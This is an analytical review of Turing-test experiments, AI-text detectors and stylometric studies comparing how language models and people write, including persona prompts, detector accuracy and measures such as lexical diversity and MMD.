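The judges in the experiment had no way of knowing that their instincts would mislead them. A judge who had read the results beforehand could have reversed her verdicts, at least until the people writing the prompts adapted.

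A win rate measures how persuasive a machine is, and its closeness to 50 per cent measures fidelity, or how hard the machine is to tell from a person. The two measures can rank the same systems differently. GPT-4.5 went from 14 points below 50 per cent without the persona to 23 points above with it, so the persona made it far more persuasive but, on this evidence, no harder to tell from a person. Llama went from 12 points below to 6 above, so the same persona made it both more persuasive and harder to tell from a person.

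An overall score near 50 per cent can also make a system seem harder to tell from a human than it is, because scores above and below 50 can average out. Llama's overall 56 per cent combines 45 per cent among undergraduates with 65 per cent on Prolific. Judges who guess also pull scores towards 50. If a fifth of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 were random, it must have won 79 per cent of the rest to reach its overall 73 per cent. For ELIZA, at most 46 per cent of the verdicts could have been random, since that many guesses would produce its entire 23 per cent score even if every attentive judge had spotted it. The comments show that many of the votes for ELIZA were not guesses, which lowers that limit.

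Jones and Bergen likewise explain the result by the judge's idea of a person, and add that a witness can also win by differing from the judge's idea of an AI. They also consider the objection that a system that performs significantly differently from people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people differ from one another too. If two real people competed, one might regularly seem more human, and a successful machine need only seem more human than most participants do.

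This answer is correct about people, but it changes whom the machine has to match. Suppose introverted 19-year-olds who write in slang would beat other people in 73 per cent of games. A machine that copied them perfectly would also win 73 per cent, despite its poor fidelity to the participants in general. Reversing the verdicts would pick out the machine no more reliably than it would pick out the teenagers.

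It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 was in that position, because every game set a person against a machine. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, which would be easy to test. If people with the same instructions won as often as GPT-4.5, its advantage would have come from the role. If they still lost, GPT-4.5 would be writing something that even people playing the role do not write. The age gap between the persona and the Prolific participants can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.5 still won 69 per cent of the undergraduate games, where the human witnesses were close to the persona's age.

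### Earlier tests with one witness

Most of the older figures come from two-party tests, in which the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. *Human or Not?*, the public game that Liu used to estimate the slowdown factor, ran such tests in 2023. It had more than 1.5 million users and 10 million conversations in its first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that players were right 73 per cent of the time when their partner was a person and 60 per cent when it was a bot, so they took bots for people in 40 per cent of those chats. Jones and Bergen criticised the game's two-minute chats for allowing only 20 seconds per turn, which ruled out complicated questions. They also objected that both players were judging at once, so people spent part of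 the time trying to prove they were human, and that there was no weak program like ELIZA to show whether players were paying attention.

Jones and Bergen's own public version allowed five minutes, and only one of the two participants judged the other. It produced 4,730 games after exclusions. They tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. Judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of 855 games with the best prompt and in 6 per cent of 18 games with the worst. The website used the more successful setups more often, so the lowest scores are based on few games. Judges called real people human 66 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent, which was higher than GPT-3.5's rate with any prompt. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 a prompt from *Human or Not?*, judges called it human in 21 per cent of 43 games, about half the rate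 at which players of that game had judged its bots human.

In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the 2026 paper, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. That may be true once someone has a good prompt, but the spread from 6 to 50 per cent in 2023 suggests that good prompts were hard to find, at least with GPT-4.

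The best-performing prompt of 2023 described someone young and a bit sassy who types in lower case, rarely writes full sentences, is bad at maths and isn't trying very hard to prove anything. Jones and Bergen also varied the number of spelling and grammar mistakes that the prompt asked for, and in all three comparisons the prompt that asked for more mistakes succeeded more often. In one, the success rate rose from 35 to 50 per cent, although the lower figure came from only 57 games.

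These results bear on an argument in the 2026 paper that a machine may fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. Misspelling is such a trick, and if judges treat mistakes as a sign of humanity, a machine that makes them can beat a person who spells well. Mistakes can't be enough on their own, since a program that misspells nonsense will not fool many people, but they could help a machine win when it would otherwise have narrowly lost.

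Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, followed up with a preregistered experiment on Prolific. They divided 500 people into human witnesses and judges, and each person played once. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the study under the same title and, according to the 2026 paper, also obtained a result of 77 per cent for GPT-4o with a persona. In another experiment, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), AI judges and new human readers read transcripts of such conversations.

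Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because the rate at which judges called it human did not differ significantly from 50 per cent. That is an odd threshold for a two-party test, since a machine indistinguishable from a person would have been called human 67 per cent of the time, as the real people were. Judges called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so as a group they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

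GPT-3.5's results show why even these two studies are hard to compare. In 2023, it succeeded in 14 per cent of 28 games with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4. In 2024, with a slightly edited version of that prompt, it succeeded in 50 per cent, while ELIZA's rate stayed at 22 per cent. The newer release of GPT-3.5 used in 2024, the different set of judges, and the very small number of games in 2023 could each explain much of the increase.

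### Why the figures do not form one line

The scores of 50 per cent in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 73 in the latest paper can't be read as a single rising trend, because two-party scores, unlike three-party ones, depend on how readily judges suspect a machine. Turing foresaw this problem with his jury. Jones and Bergen point out that people easily recognise a human when machines are poor, but begin to mistake humans for machines as they come to expect more of AI. A machine's two-party score could therefore fall from one year to the next because the public had grown warier.

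Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people perceive from how readily they say yes, gives a rough way to convert between two-party and three-party results. The conversion assumes that every witness gives the judge some impression of being human, and that the strength of these impressions follows a bell curve of the same width for people and machines. In a two-party test, the judge says "human" if the impression is stronger than some threshold. In a three-party test, she needs no threshold because she picks the witness who makes the stronger impression.

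On these assumptions, GPT-4's two-party score of 54 per cent, against 67 for people, corresponds to a three-party win rate of about 41 per cent. Its score of 49.7 against 66 in the earlier study corresponds to about 38 per cent. ELIZA's 22 against 67 corresponds to about 20 per cent, close to the 23 per cent it won when Jones and Bergen ran three-party games. So the two-party results that look like a pass are probably equivalent to three-party win rates well below 50 per cent.

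The converted figures of 38, 41 and 73 rise more steeply than the raw ones, but they still do not measure progress in the models, because the judges, prompts and witnesses also changed between studies. GPT-4o's 77 per cent cannot be converted without the rate for real people in the same experiment. That figure comes from a two-party test with a persona, while GPT-4o's 21 per cent win rate comes from three-party games without one, so the gap between them does not show that GPT-4o got worse. Jones and Bergen also cite two three-party tests by other researchers in which judges picked out older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

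Questions about human experiences may also have become less useful to judges. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked them were right in 75 per cent of games, close to the 78 per cent for those who asked about logic or maths. In the later three-party games, they were among the least useful questions. Both the models and the rules differed, so this is only a hint that models have caught up with humans on these questions.

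### Finnish conversations and group chats

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finland in May 2026. They predicted it would fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal language. Segersven had also found similar limits in an earlier test among rock climbers, where a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

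Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment, each judging one game while answering another judge's questions. Judges typed a question, then saw one answer from a person and one from the model side by side. They had to ask at least three questions and asked about five on average. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, much longer than Jones and Bergen's, but included few exchanges for their length.

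At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, because the result did not differ significantly from chance. But with 36 games, the 95 per cent interval for the win rate is about 32 to 65 per cent. That range includes the win rates of GPT-4.5 and Llama without a persona, 36 and 38 per cent, so ChatGPT 5.2 may have done very well or no better than those two.

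The researchers obtained the prompt by giving the model the description of the game that the human players received and asking it to write instructions that would let a language model play the part credibly. If ChatGPT 5.2 did perform near chance on a prompt it had written for itself, models may be getting better at working out what it takes to seem human, which Bergen had considered their weak point. However, the researchers also had the platform tell the model, for every answer, to write about as many words as the human respondent had written, which an impostor on the internet would not know.

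A score near chance can conceal differences between the kinds of evidence judges use. Segersven and Henttonen classified 178 judgements, one for each question, by the main kind of evidence behind them. Of these, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The reversal argument therefore applies to this part of the evidence, since judges could have used the model's language to identify it if they had read the clue the other way round. Judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better still, but there were only 24 of those. The classification is uncertain, since the two researchers at first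 disagreed about 39 per cent of the judgements.

People were much better at spotting machines in Di Maio and colleagues' Turing Hotel experiment. Seventeen people and 19 software agents met in anonymous rooms of four and chatted for three minutes, then everyone said which of the others were human. An answer counted as right only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. Human participants had an accuracy of 72 per cent, which Di Maio and colleagues compare with a chance level of 12.5 per cent. That chance level assumes that guessers consider every combination equally likely, so someone who suspected that most of the room was software could beat it without reading the chat. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its measures of error refer to humans or to machines, which makes it hard to tell what kind of mistake people made.

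The agents ran on four open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model in Jones and Bergen's games. The largest of the four was the easiest to detect, at 74 per cent accuracy, and the second largest was the hardest, at 64 per cent. Size therefore made no clear difference within this small range.

The agents also wrote more than three times as many words per message as people, who averaged 5.3. They sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Message length can't fully explain how people detected the agents, because the wordiest model was detected about as often as the others. But habits like these are the easiest to change with a prompt, so the Turing Hotel's 72 per cent may reflect the agents' instructions as much as the models' ability to imitate people.

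## Why people and software disagree about what looks human

The judges in Jones and Bergen's games usually failed to recognise GPT-4.5 when it had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector, later picked out the human witness about nine times in ten from transcripts of many of the same games. The chats therefore contained plenty of evidence about which witness was the machine, but the judges missed or misread it.

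### Two kinds of evidence

Some evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote a text lies only in how often the writer makes particular choices. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the manuscript of their 2026 paper, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, for example, asked people and programs to name the dominant colour of a picture. A classifier given only the colour names could tell human answers from machine answers at better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the long tail of human answers, the many colour names that people use only occasionally. Someone looking at a single answer can't see this tail, because it exists only across many answers.

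The other kind of evidence is the meaning of a witness's replies and how it behaves. A witness may contradict itself, dodge a question or talk too easily about advanced chemistry. When judges in one of Zhang and colleagues' live tests asked personal or unsafe questions, the program sometimes apologised and explained that it was an AI, and any reader could identify it from a single reply like that.

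The two kinds overlap. Overuse of the word "crucial" is a difference in word frequency, but someone who has read hundreds of chatbot essays will notice it.

### How detectors and model judges reach a verdict

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and language models on Jones and Bergen's transcripts. One detector, DetectGPT, makes many small changes to a passage without changing its meaning, then uses a language model to calculate how probable the original and altered versions are. Text from a language model tends to use wording that such models rate as highly probable, so most changes lower the probability. Human wording is not as close to a peak in probability, so changing it makes less difference. DetectGPT therefore treats a large average drop in probability as evidence that a machine wrote the passage.

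According to Hager and colleagues, GPTZero also works from token probabilities, but it is trained on the output of popular language models. It returns a probability that the text is human, machine-written or mixed. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that a rival detector, Pangram, divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, then produces an overall score.

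A language model can act as judge without special training. Hager and colleagues gave each model two transcripts, told it to ignore the interrogator's messages, warned it that the AI was highly advanced, and asked it to answer A or B without giving reasons. They describe the models as judging by meaning rather than by statistics. That is a reasonable inference from the models' mistakes, but the models could also have responded to word frequencies, and a one-letter answer doesn't show what evidence they used.

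More capable models are generally better at identifying whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy at this task and general capability across 61 models. Extra reasoning time seems to matter less. In Hager and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got only two more pairs right at its maximum reasoning setting than with no reasoning, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse.

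### The same conversations, judged again

Inverse Turing Bench is named after Stuart Watt's 1996 proposal to make the machine the judge. Hager and colleagues, including Cameron Jones, left out the shorter conversations and kept 557 pairs of transcripts. The judge had to pick the human witness in each pair.

GPTZero was right on 89.4 per cent of pairs when it received only the witnesses' messages. Its score fell to 86.2 per cent when Hager and colleagues included the interrogator's messages, which are always human and so dilute the evidence. DetectGPT managed only 46.3 per cent, with a very small language model supplying the probabilities. The best language models came between GPTZero and the human judges:

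| Judge | All 557 pairs | 286 pairs without a persona | 271 pairs with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona removed most of the cues that the two language models had been relying on, and it misled people more often than not. People were right on only 40 per cent of the persona pairs, while Opus was right on about 60 per cent. GPT-3.5, the oldest language model among the judges, made the same kind of mistake as people throughout and was right on only 39.9 per cent of all pairs.

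GPTZero's accuracy, by contrast, hardly changed with the persona. If its ELIZA score comes from the same run, 25 of its 59 mistakes were on ELIZA. Even if the other 34 had all been on persona pairs, GPTZero would have been right on 87 per cent of those pairs.

The persona prompt told the models never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes and usually to reply in fewer than five words. Following these rules hides the articulate, helpful manner that gave the models away without a persona. Nobody has published what GPTZero detected instead. A model may follow such rules more consistently than a person, who would still type an apostrophe now and then. Word frequencies alone probably don't explain the result, since a simple classifier that Hager and colleagues trained on the frequencies of the witnesses' words scored 47 per cent. A small neural network trained on the whole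 dialogues scored 78 per cent, though it could also use the interrogators' reactions. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail but withheld that analysis so that developers could not tune their systems to the benchmark.

The ranking of the judges reversed on ELIZA. Opus and GPT-5.5 identified it every time, while GPTZero was right on 59 per cent of the 61 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. ELIZA's canned questions are obviously mechanical to anyone who follows the conversation, but ELIZA dates from the 1960s and does not produce the statistical patterns of a modern language model. Hager and colleagues reasonably conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

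Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also newer than the models they judged, so their training data may have included text from those models. Hager and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on models of the same age as the judges. Until someone runs those tests, the scores measure only how well newer models recognise text from older ones.

The comparison with people also needs care, because the human scores appear to be the verdicts of the original interrogators, who had five minutes and had to think of questions while following two chats. The software worked on finished transcripts without that pressure. A person reading the same transcripts without a time limit might have done better than 54.6 per cent. But the interrogators could choose what to ask, and their questions produced the evidence the software later used.

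### Simple classifiers in six tasks

Zhang and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) also found that software could beat people. In most of their tests, a judge saw one finished response or conversation and had to say whether a human or a machine had produced it. Human judges labelled human captions correctly 67 per cent of the time and machine captions 46 per cent. For conversations the figures were 66 and 47, and for word associations 58 and 47. Judges recognised people somewhat better than chance and machines slightly worse than chance because they tended to answer "human".

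The main software judges were simple. For captions, an OpenAI program turned each one into 4,096 numbers that represent its content, and a classifier learned to separate human captions from machine ones using those numbers. It labelled 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions correctly without any information about the pictures. In the conversation task it was right about 65 and 67 per cent of the time, although it received only single sentences while people read the whole exchange.

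People called the chatbot BlenderBot human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to another program, which was more often than they called real people talking to each other human. But the classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other system.

Part of the software's advantage came from training, since the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples and most human judges had none. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some people feedback on a small number of trials and retrained the classifiers on the same number. People then did better than the classifier on captions and about equally well on conversations, while the classifier kept its lead on word associations. The classifiers were also less accurate on systems absent from their training, where they still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse on conversations.

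Given no examples, ChatGPT did nearly ten points worse than people at judging captions, but it beat them on all three vision tasks. One of those tasks was telling real eye movements from simulated ones, for which people have little intuition. When Zhang and colleagues laid genuine-looking eye movements over the wrong picture as a check, human judges were right only half the time.

People did much better when they could ask questions than when they read finished transcripts. In a live three-party version with GPT-3.5, judges identified the human every time. In a follow-up with 28 judges and 188 trials, judges sometimes failed against Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, but they detected it better the more exchanges they had. Someone reading a finished transcript has only the evidence that happened to come up, and the speakers in the recorded conversations had not been trying to expose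 anyone.

The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that the ability to imitate people shows minimal correlation with conventional measures of AI performance, but the direct evidence comes only from image captioning. Zhang and colleagues compared how easily judges detected each captioning system with its scores on BLEU and CIDEr, two standard measures that reward captions for resembling ones people wrote. The GIT system scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP was better at imitating people. Other pairs of systems were about equally easy to detect despite quite different scores.

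These results show that sharing more words with human captions doesn't necessarily make a caption pass as human. But they cover only nine captioning systems and two measures of a narrow skill, so we can't infer from them whether general capability helps a chatbot pass in conversation. The large general-purpose models in the comparison also imitated people as well as or better than several of the specialised ones.

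### Whether skilled readers close the gap

In most studies, ordinary readers are bad at telling machine text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. It also cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55 per cent. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) concludes that people can't tell, based on 2,318 judgements of news text written by six families of models. People did better in some studies, such as *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, where they identified the source of moral justifications more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time. Response length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses.

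Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey of peer reviewers in human–computer interaction who did not do significantly better than chance on abstracts from their own field.

Experience with chatbots can make people much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro write a counterpart to each, with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. In the first batch, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57 per cent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones. Five readers who often used the models for writing and editing flagged 93 per cent of the machine articles and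 no more than 4 per cent of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

Nobody told these expert readers which answers were right, so they must have learned from their daily work. They knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the other readers suspected any fancy word. They also expected people to make more grammatical errors than machines, while the others believed the reverse. Their other clues included formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and the use of grander verbs to avoid repeating "says".

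Much of the near-perfect result comes from taking a majority vote. If five readers each miss 7 per cent of machine articles and their mistakes are independent, the majority will miss about one in 300. The group matched the best software, but a typical member did not. Averaged over the whole study, an individual expert caught 87 per cent of machine articles and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of human ones. Pangram caught 98 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent, while GPTZero caught 85 per cent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent.

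The experts also varied widely. One caught most articles by GPT-4o and all by Claude, but only five of the 30 by o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions designed to evade detection. Russell and colleagues found that this expert had relied too much on signs of informality. Jones and Bergen's judges may have made the same mistake with the slangy persona. The other four experts caught between 87 and 100 per cent of the disguised articles, though one of them also flagged nearly a quarter of the human articles in that batch.

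The experts' skill was hard to pass on. Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' explanations into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o, which then recognised every ordinary GPT-4o article as AI-written but only one in 30 of the disguised o1-pro articles. Evidently, either a list of clues could not capture everything the experts noticed, or GPT-4o could not apply the list.

Readers trained in creative writing may respond to some of the same features as detectors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with master's-level training in writing liked a text less the more strongly the detector Pangram identified it as machine-written. This link was much weaker among college-educated general readers. Clichés and other measured features of style accounted for only 16 per cent of it. However, the readers were choosing which texts they preferred, and might not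 have been able to say which ones a machine wrote.

There is little evidence yet that skill closes the gap in chats. Jones and Bergen found no reliable benefit from frequent chatbot use, and the 33 AI experts whom Zhang and colleagues recruited were better than other judges at recognising machine responses but not at recognising human ones. A chat gives an expert far less text to judge than an article does, and a five-word reply is too short to contain signs such as a vaguely optimistic conclusion. Nobody has yet tested Russell and colleagues' experts in chats with a machine that has a good persona prompt, which would be the obvious experiment.

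### What a verdict can establish

A judge's accuracy at telling human from machine text sets a minimum for TV, the total variation distance between the two. Zhang and colleagues' human judges were right 56.5 per cent of the time, averaged across the two kinds of caption, so TV is at least 2 × 0.565 − 1, or 0.13. Zhang and colleagues' classifier was right 77.5 per cent of the time, so TV is at least 0.55. People's poor performance was therefore compatible with a difference at least four times as large as the one they detected.

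A high minimum doesn't show what the difference is. Given a long enough text, software could easily identify a program that never typed two spaces in a row, but no reader would notice or care. Zhang and colleagues looked for simple explanations of this kind in punctuation, parts of speech, and the length and frequency of words, but none of these reliably separated people from machines across tasks. We therefore don't know whether their classifiers were responding to something a reader would recognise. Only tests with members of the public can show whether a machine can pass with the public, and GPTZero's 89 per cent has no bearing on that question.

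We can conclude much less from a detector's failure than from its success. In the copyrighted-books study, Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the texts that models wrote from prompts alone, but only 3 per cent of those from models trained further on the books. The extra training seems to have made the prose more human in ways that readers noticed too. But GPTZero did little better than chance on ELIZA's conversation, which is far from human.

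Detectors can also disagree about the same text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on new texts from recent models. But when the newspaper study ran both on 1,000 published articles, they disagreed on 118 of them. Pangram classified 108 of those as AI, while GPTZero classified them as human. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong. Some disagreements may reflect different rules for mixed authorship. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2 per cent of the words, whereas Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount.

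If GPTZero's score on these games fell from 89 per cent to 60 with a future model, that model's writing might be more like people's, or it might just be less like the model output GPTZero was trained on. A detector trained on the new model's output could help show which explanation is right.

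## Whether newer models write more like people

Linguists can avoid the ambiguity of a detector's failure by comparing human and model texts directly. They collect human texts of one kind, such as news reports, and have a model write a counterpart to each from the same headline or instructions. Then they measure features of both sets, such as sentence length or the share of verbs in the past tense, and calculate how much the sets differ. If newer models write more like people, this difference should shrink from one generation to the next.

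The texts have to match in subject and genre because both affect the counts. A court report contains more past-tense verbs than a recipe, whoever wrote it. The result also depends on which features the researchers count, since two sets of texts may have the same counts and still differ in ways nobody measured.

Several comparisons of this kind have found that newer models write less like people than older ones did. They are the strongest evidence that models' ordinary writing (text written without instructions to pass as a person) has stopped becoming more humanlike, or has even become less so.

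### Two generations of news writing

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models on the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. The six older models were base models from before October 2023: four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The six newer ones were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, a later Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. Each model received a headline and the first three words of the paragraph. The human paragraphs came from October 2023 to January 2024 and from February to May 2025.

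A computer grammar of English then analysed every sentence. It identified the construction of each phrase and gave each word a detailed grammatical type, such as a verb that introduces a reported statement ("Critics said ..."). To measure how varied these were, Gude and colleagues borrowed two formulas that ecologists use for the variety of species:

Shannon index = −Σ p ln p

Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

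Here p is the share of each construction or word type in the whole set. The Shannon index is entropy, and the Simpson index is the probability that two items picked at random are of different types. If a writer used only two constructions, equally often, the indices would be 0.69 and 0.50. If she used one of them 90 per cent of the time, they would fall to 0.33 and 0.18.

The newspaper's variety hardly changed between the two periods. It used more varied constructions than any model, and the newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones. The older models used more varied word types than the newspaper, while the newer models used less varied word types than the newspaper. Gude and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are no closer to human news writing. They suggest that the newer models avoid names, dates and other specifics that might be wrong. GPT-4o, for example,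 wrote very few quotations.

The sentence lengths they report make the change easier to picture:

| Source | Average sentence (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% |
| LLaMA 65B, base | 18.8 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.4 | 38% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 29.9 | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 25.9 | 4% |
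| GPT-4o, instruction-tuned | 26.0 | 1% |

The older Mistral's sentences were on average four tokens shorter than the newspaper's, and the newer Mistral's are nearly four tokens longer, so the average is about as far off as before. But the average doesn't show most of the change. A third of the newspaper's sentences are short, and the newer Mistral almost never writes a short one.

The study can't separate the effect of a model's later date from the effects of post-training and prompting, because the newer models were also instruction-tuned and given a different prompt. The base models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. Those instructions alone might discourage short sentences and fragments. Size can't explain Mistral's change, because both versions have seven billion parameters.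 Showing whether the underlying models had got worse would require comparing old and new base models on the same continuation task.

### Vocabulary in student-style essays

Every version of ChatGPT is an assistant, so a switch from base models to assistants can't explain the change in its essays. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, asked four versions, 30 times each, an English-language exam question about whether it is better to have broad knowledge or to specialise. For comparison, 240 people recruited through Prolific wrote one answer each. Half were native English speakers, and the group's education ranged from high school to a doctorate.

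The researchers measured six aspects of vocabulary. Volume is the number of words, and abundance is the number of different words. Variety is the average number of different words in each run of 50 words. Evenness is how equally a text uses its different words, and disparity is how many of its words share a meaning. Dispersion, despite its name, rises when a word recurs within 20 words of its last use. The human figures below are averages over the eight groups of writers.

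| Writer | Volume | Abundance | Variety | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 501 | 313 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

ChatGPT-4.5 came closest to people in length, but it and o4 mini were further from people in variety and dispersion than the two older versions were. The two newer versions also used their words more evenly than the older ones, which were already more even than people. Disparity was nearly the same for all the models and for people. The eight human groups did not differ significantly on any measure, so the models' writing was not simply like that of one group, such as people with doctorates.

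The change in variety is large compared with the differences between people. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of people would score as high as a typical ChatGPT-3.5 essay, but fewer than 0.2 per cent would score as high as a typical ChatGPT-4.5 essay. The spread in variety among the models' essays was also less than half that among the human essays. A classifier that used only the four measures unaffected by length correctly labelled 70 of 72 test essays as human or machine.

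These results need not contradict Gude and colleagues' finding that variety had fallen, because the two studies measured different kinds of variety. Kendro and colleagues counted different words within one essay, while Gude and colleagues counted grammatical types over thousands of paragraphs. A writer who avoids repeating words will score high within each essay, even if all her essays are structured alike. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) also found greater lexical diversity in machine text than in human text, across eight models and five kinds of writing. A rise or fall in variety therefore doesn't by itself show whether models write more like people. That depends on the distance between machine and human text, which Kendro and colleagues and Gude and colleagues both found had grown.

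Kendro and colleagues' evidence is still narrow because they used one question and one company's models. Also, o4 mini is a small model designed for reasoning rather than a successor to ChatGPT-4.5. The human writers earned a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. The first version of the paper concluded that language models in general do not produce texts with human-like lexical diversity. The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With “Human-Like” Lexical Diversity?* (2026), limits the conclusion to ChatGPT's responses to this essay question, which is all the data can support.

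### A single distance for 67 features

A model may get closer to human writing on some features and further from it on others, so studying one feature at a time can't show whether it is closer overall. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) combined 67 features into a single measure of distance from human writing. The linguist Douglas Biber chose the features in 1988 to describe how kinds of English differ. They include past-tense verbs, adjectives before nouns, and nominalisations (abstract nouns derived from other words, such as "development").

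The distance is called Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity score for any two texts, which is 1 if their counts are identical and approaches 0 as the counts move apart. In a simple version, the score is e^(−d²/2), where d is the straight-line distance between the two sets of counts. Then

MMD² = average similarity between human texts + average similarity between model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

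Suppose there are only two features, past-tense verbs and nominalisations per 100 words, and only two texts from each source. (The figures are invented.)

| Source | First text | Second text | MMD² from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 past tense, 3 nominalisations | 3 past tense, 1 nominalisation | 0 |
| Model A | 2 past tense, 2 nominalisations | 2 past tense, 2 nominalisations | 0.77 |
| Model B | 1 past tense, 1 nominalisation | 3 past tense, 3 nominalisations | 0.75 |

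The human texts, Model A's texts and Model B's texts all average two of each feature, so a comparison of averages would find no difference. The d² between the two human texts is 8, which gives a similarity of 0.02. Each text is also paired with itself, so the average similarity between human texts is 0.51. Model A's texts are identical, so their average similarity is 1. Each has a d² of 2 from each human text, which gives a similarity of 0.37. The result for Model A is 0.51 + 1 − (2 × 0.37), or 0.77. MMD detects that Model A's texts are too uniform. It also detects that Model B has the right spread on each feature but combines the features wrongly, since people in this example use many nominalisations when they use few past-tense verbs.

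In the actual calculation, Nieth and colleagues put the 67 counts on a common scale and adjust the similarity score to the typical distance between texts. Two samples of human writing never match exactly, so the researchers also estimated how large an MMD to expect from chance by repeatedly drawing two samples of 600 human texts. MMD² almost always stayed below about 0.0025.

Nieth and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned open models: Apertus 70B and two each from the Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each wrote conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and BBC-style news. The human texts all dated from before ChatGPT's release, to keep machine writing out of the sample. In every kind of text, every model's writing was further from the human writing than chance would explain. As a check, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the 67 counts,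 pooling the texts from all seven models.

| Kind of text | Closest to people | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Qwen 3 | 98.8% |
| Research introductions | Apertus 70B | 95.1% |
| How-to articles | Apertus 70B | 92.0% |
| Stories | Qwen 3 | 92.3% |
| News | Qwen 3 | 95.4% |

Larger models did not reliably write more like people. The two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closer to human writing than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in conversation, stories and news. All the models used longer words than people, and nearly all used more nominalisations and fewer past-tense verbs. Their texts also tended to vary less than people's, except in conversation.

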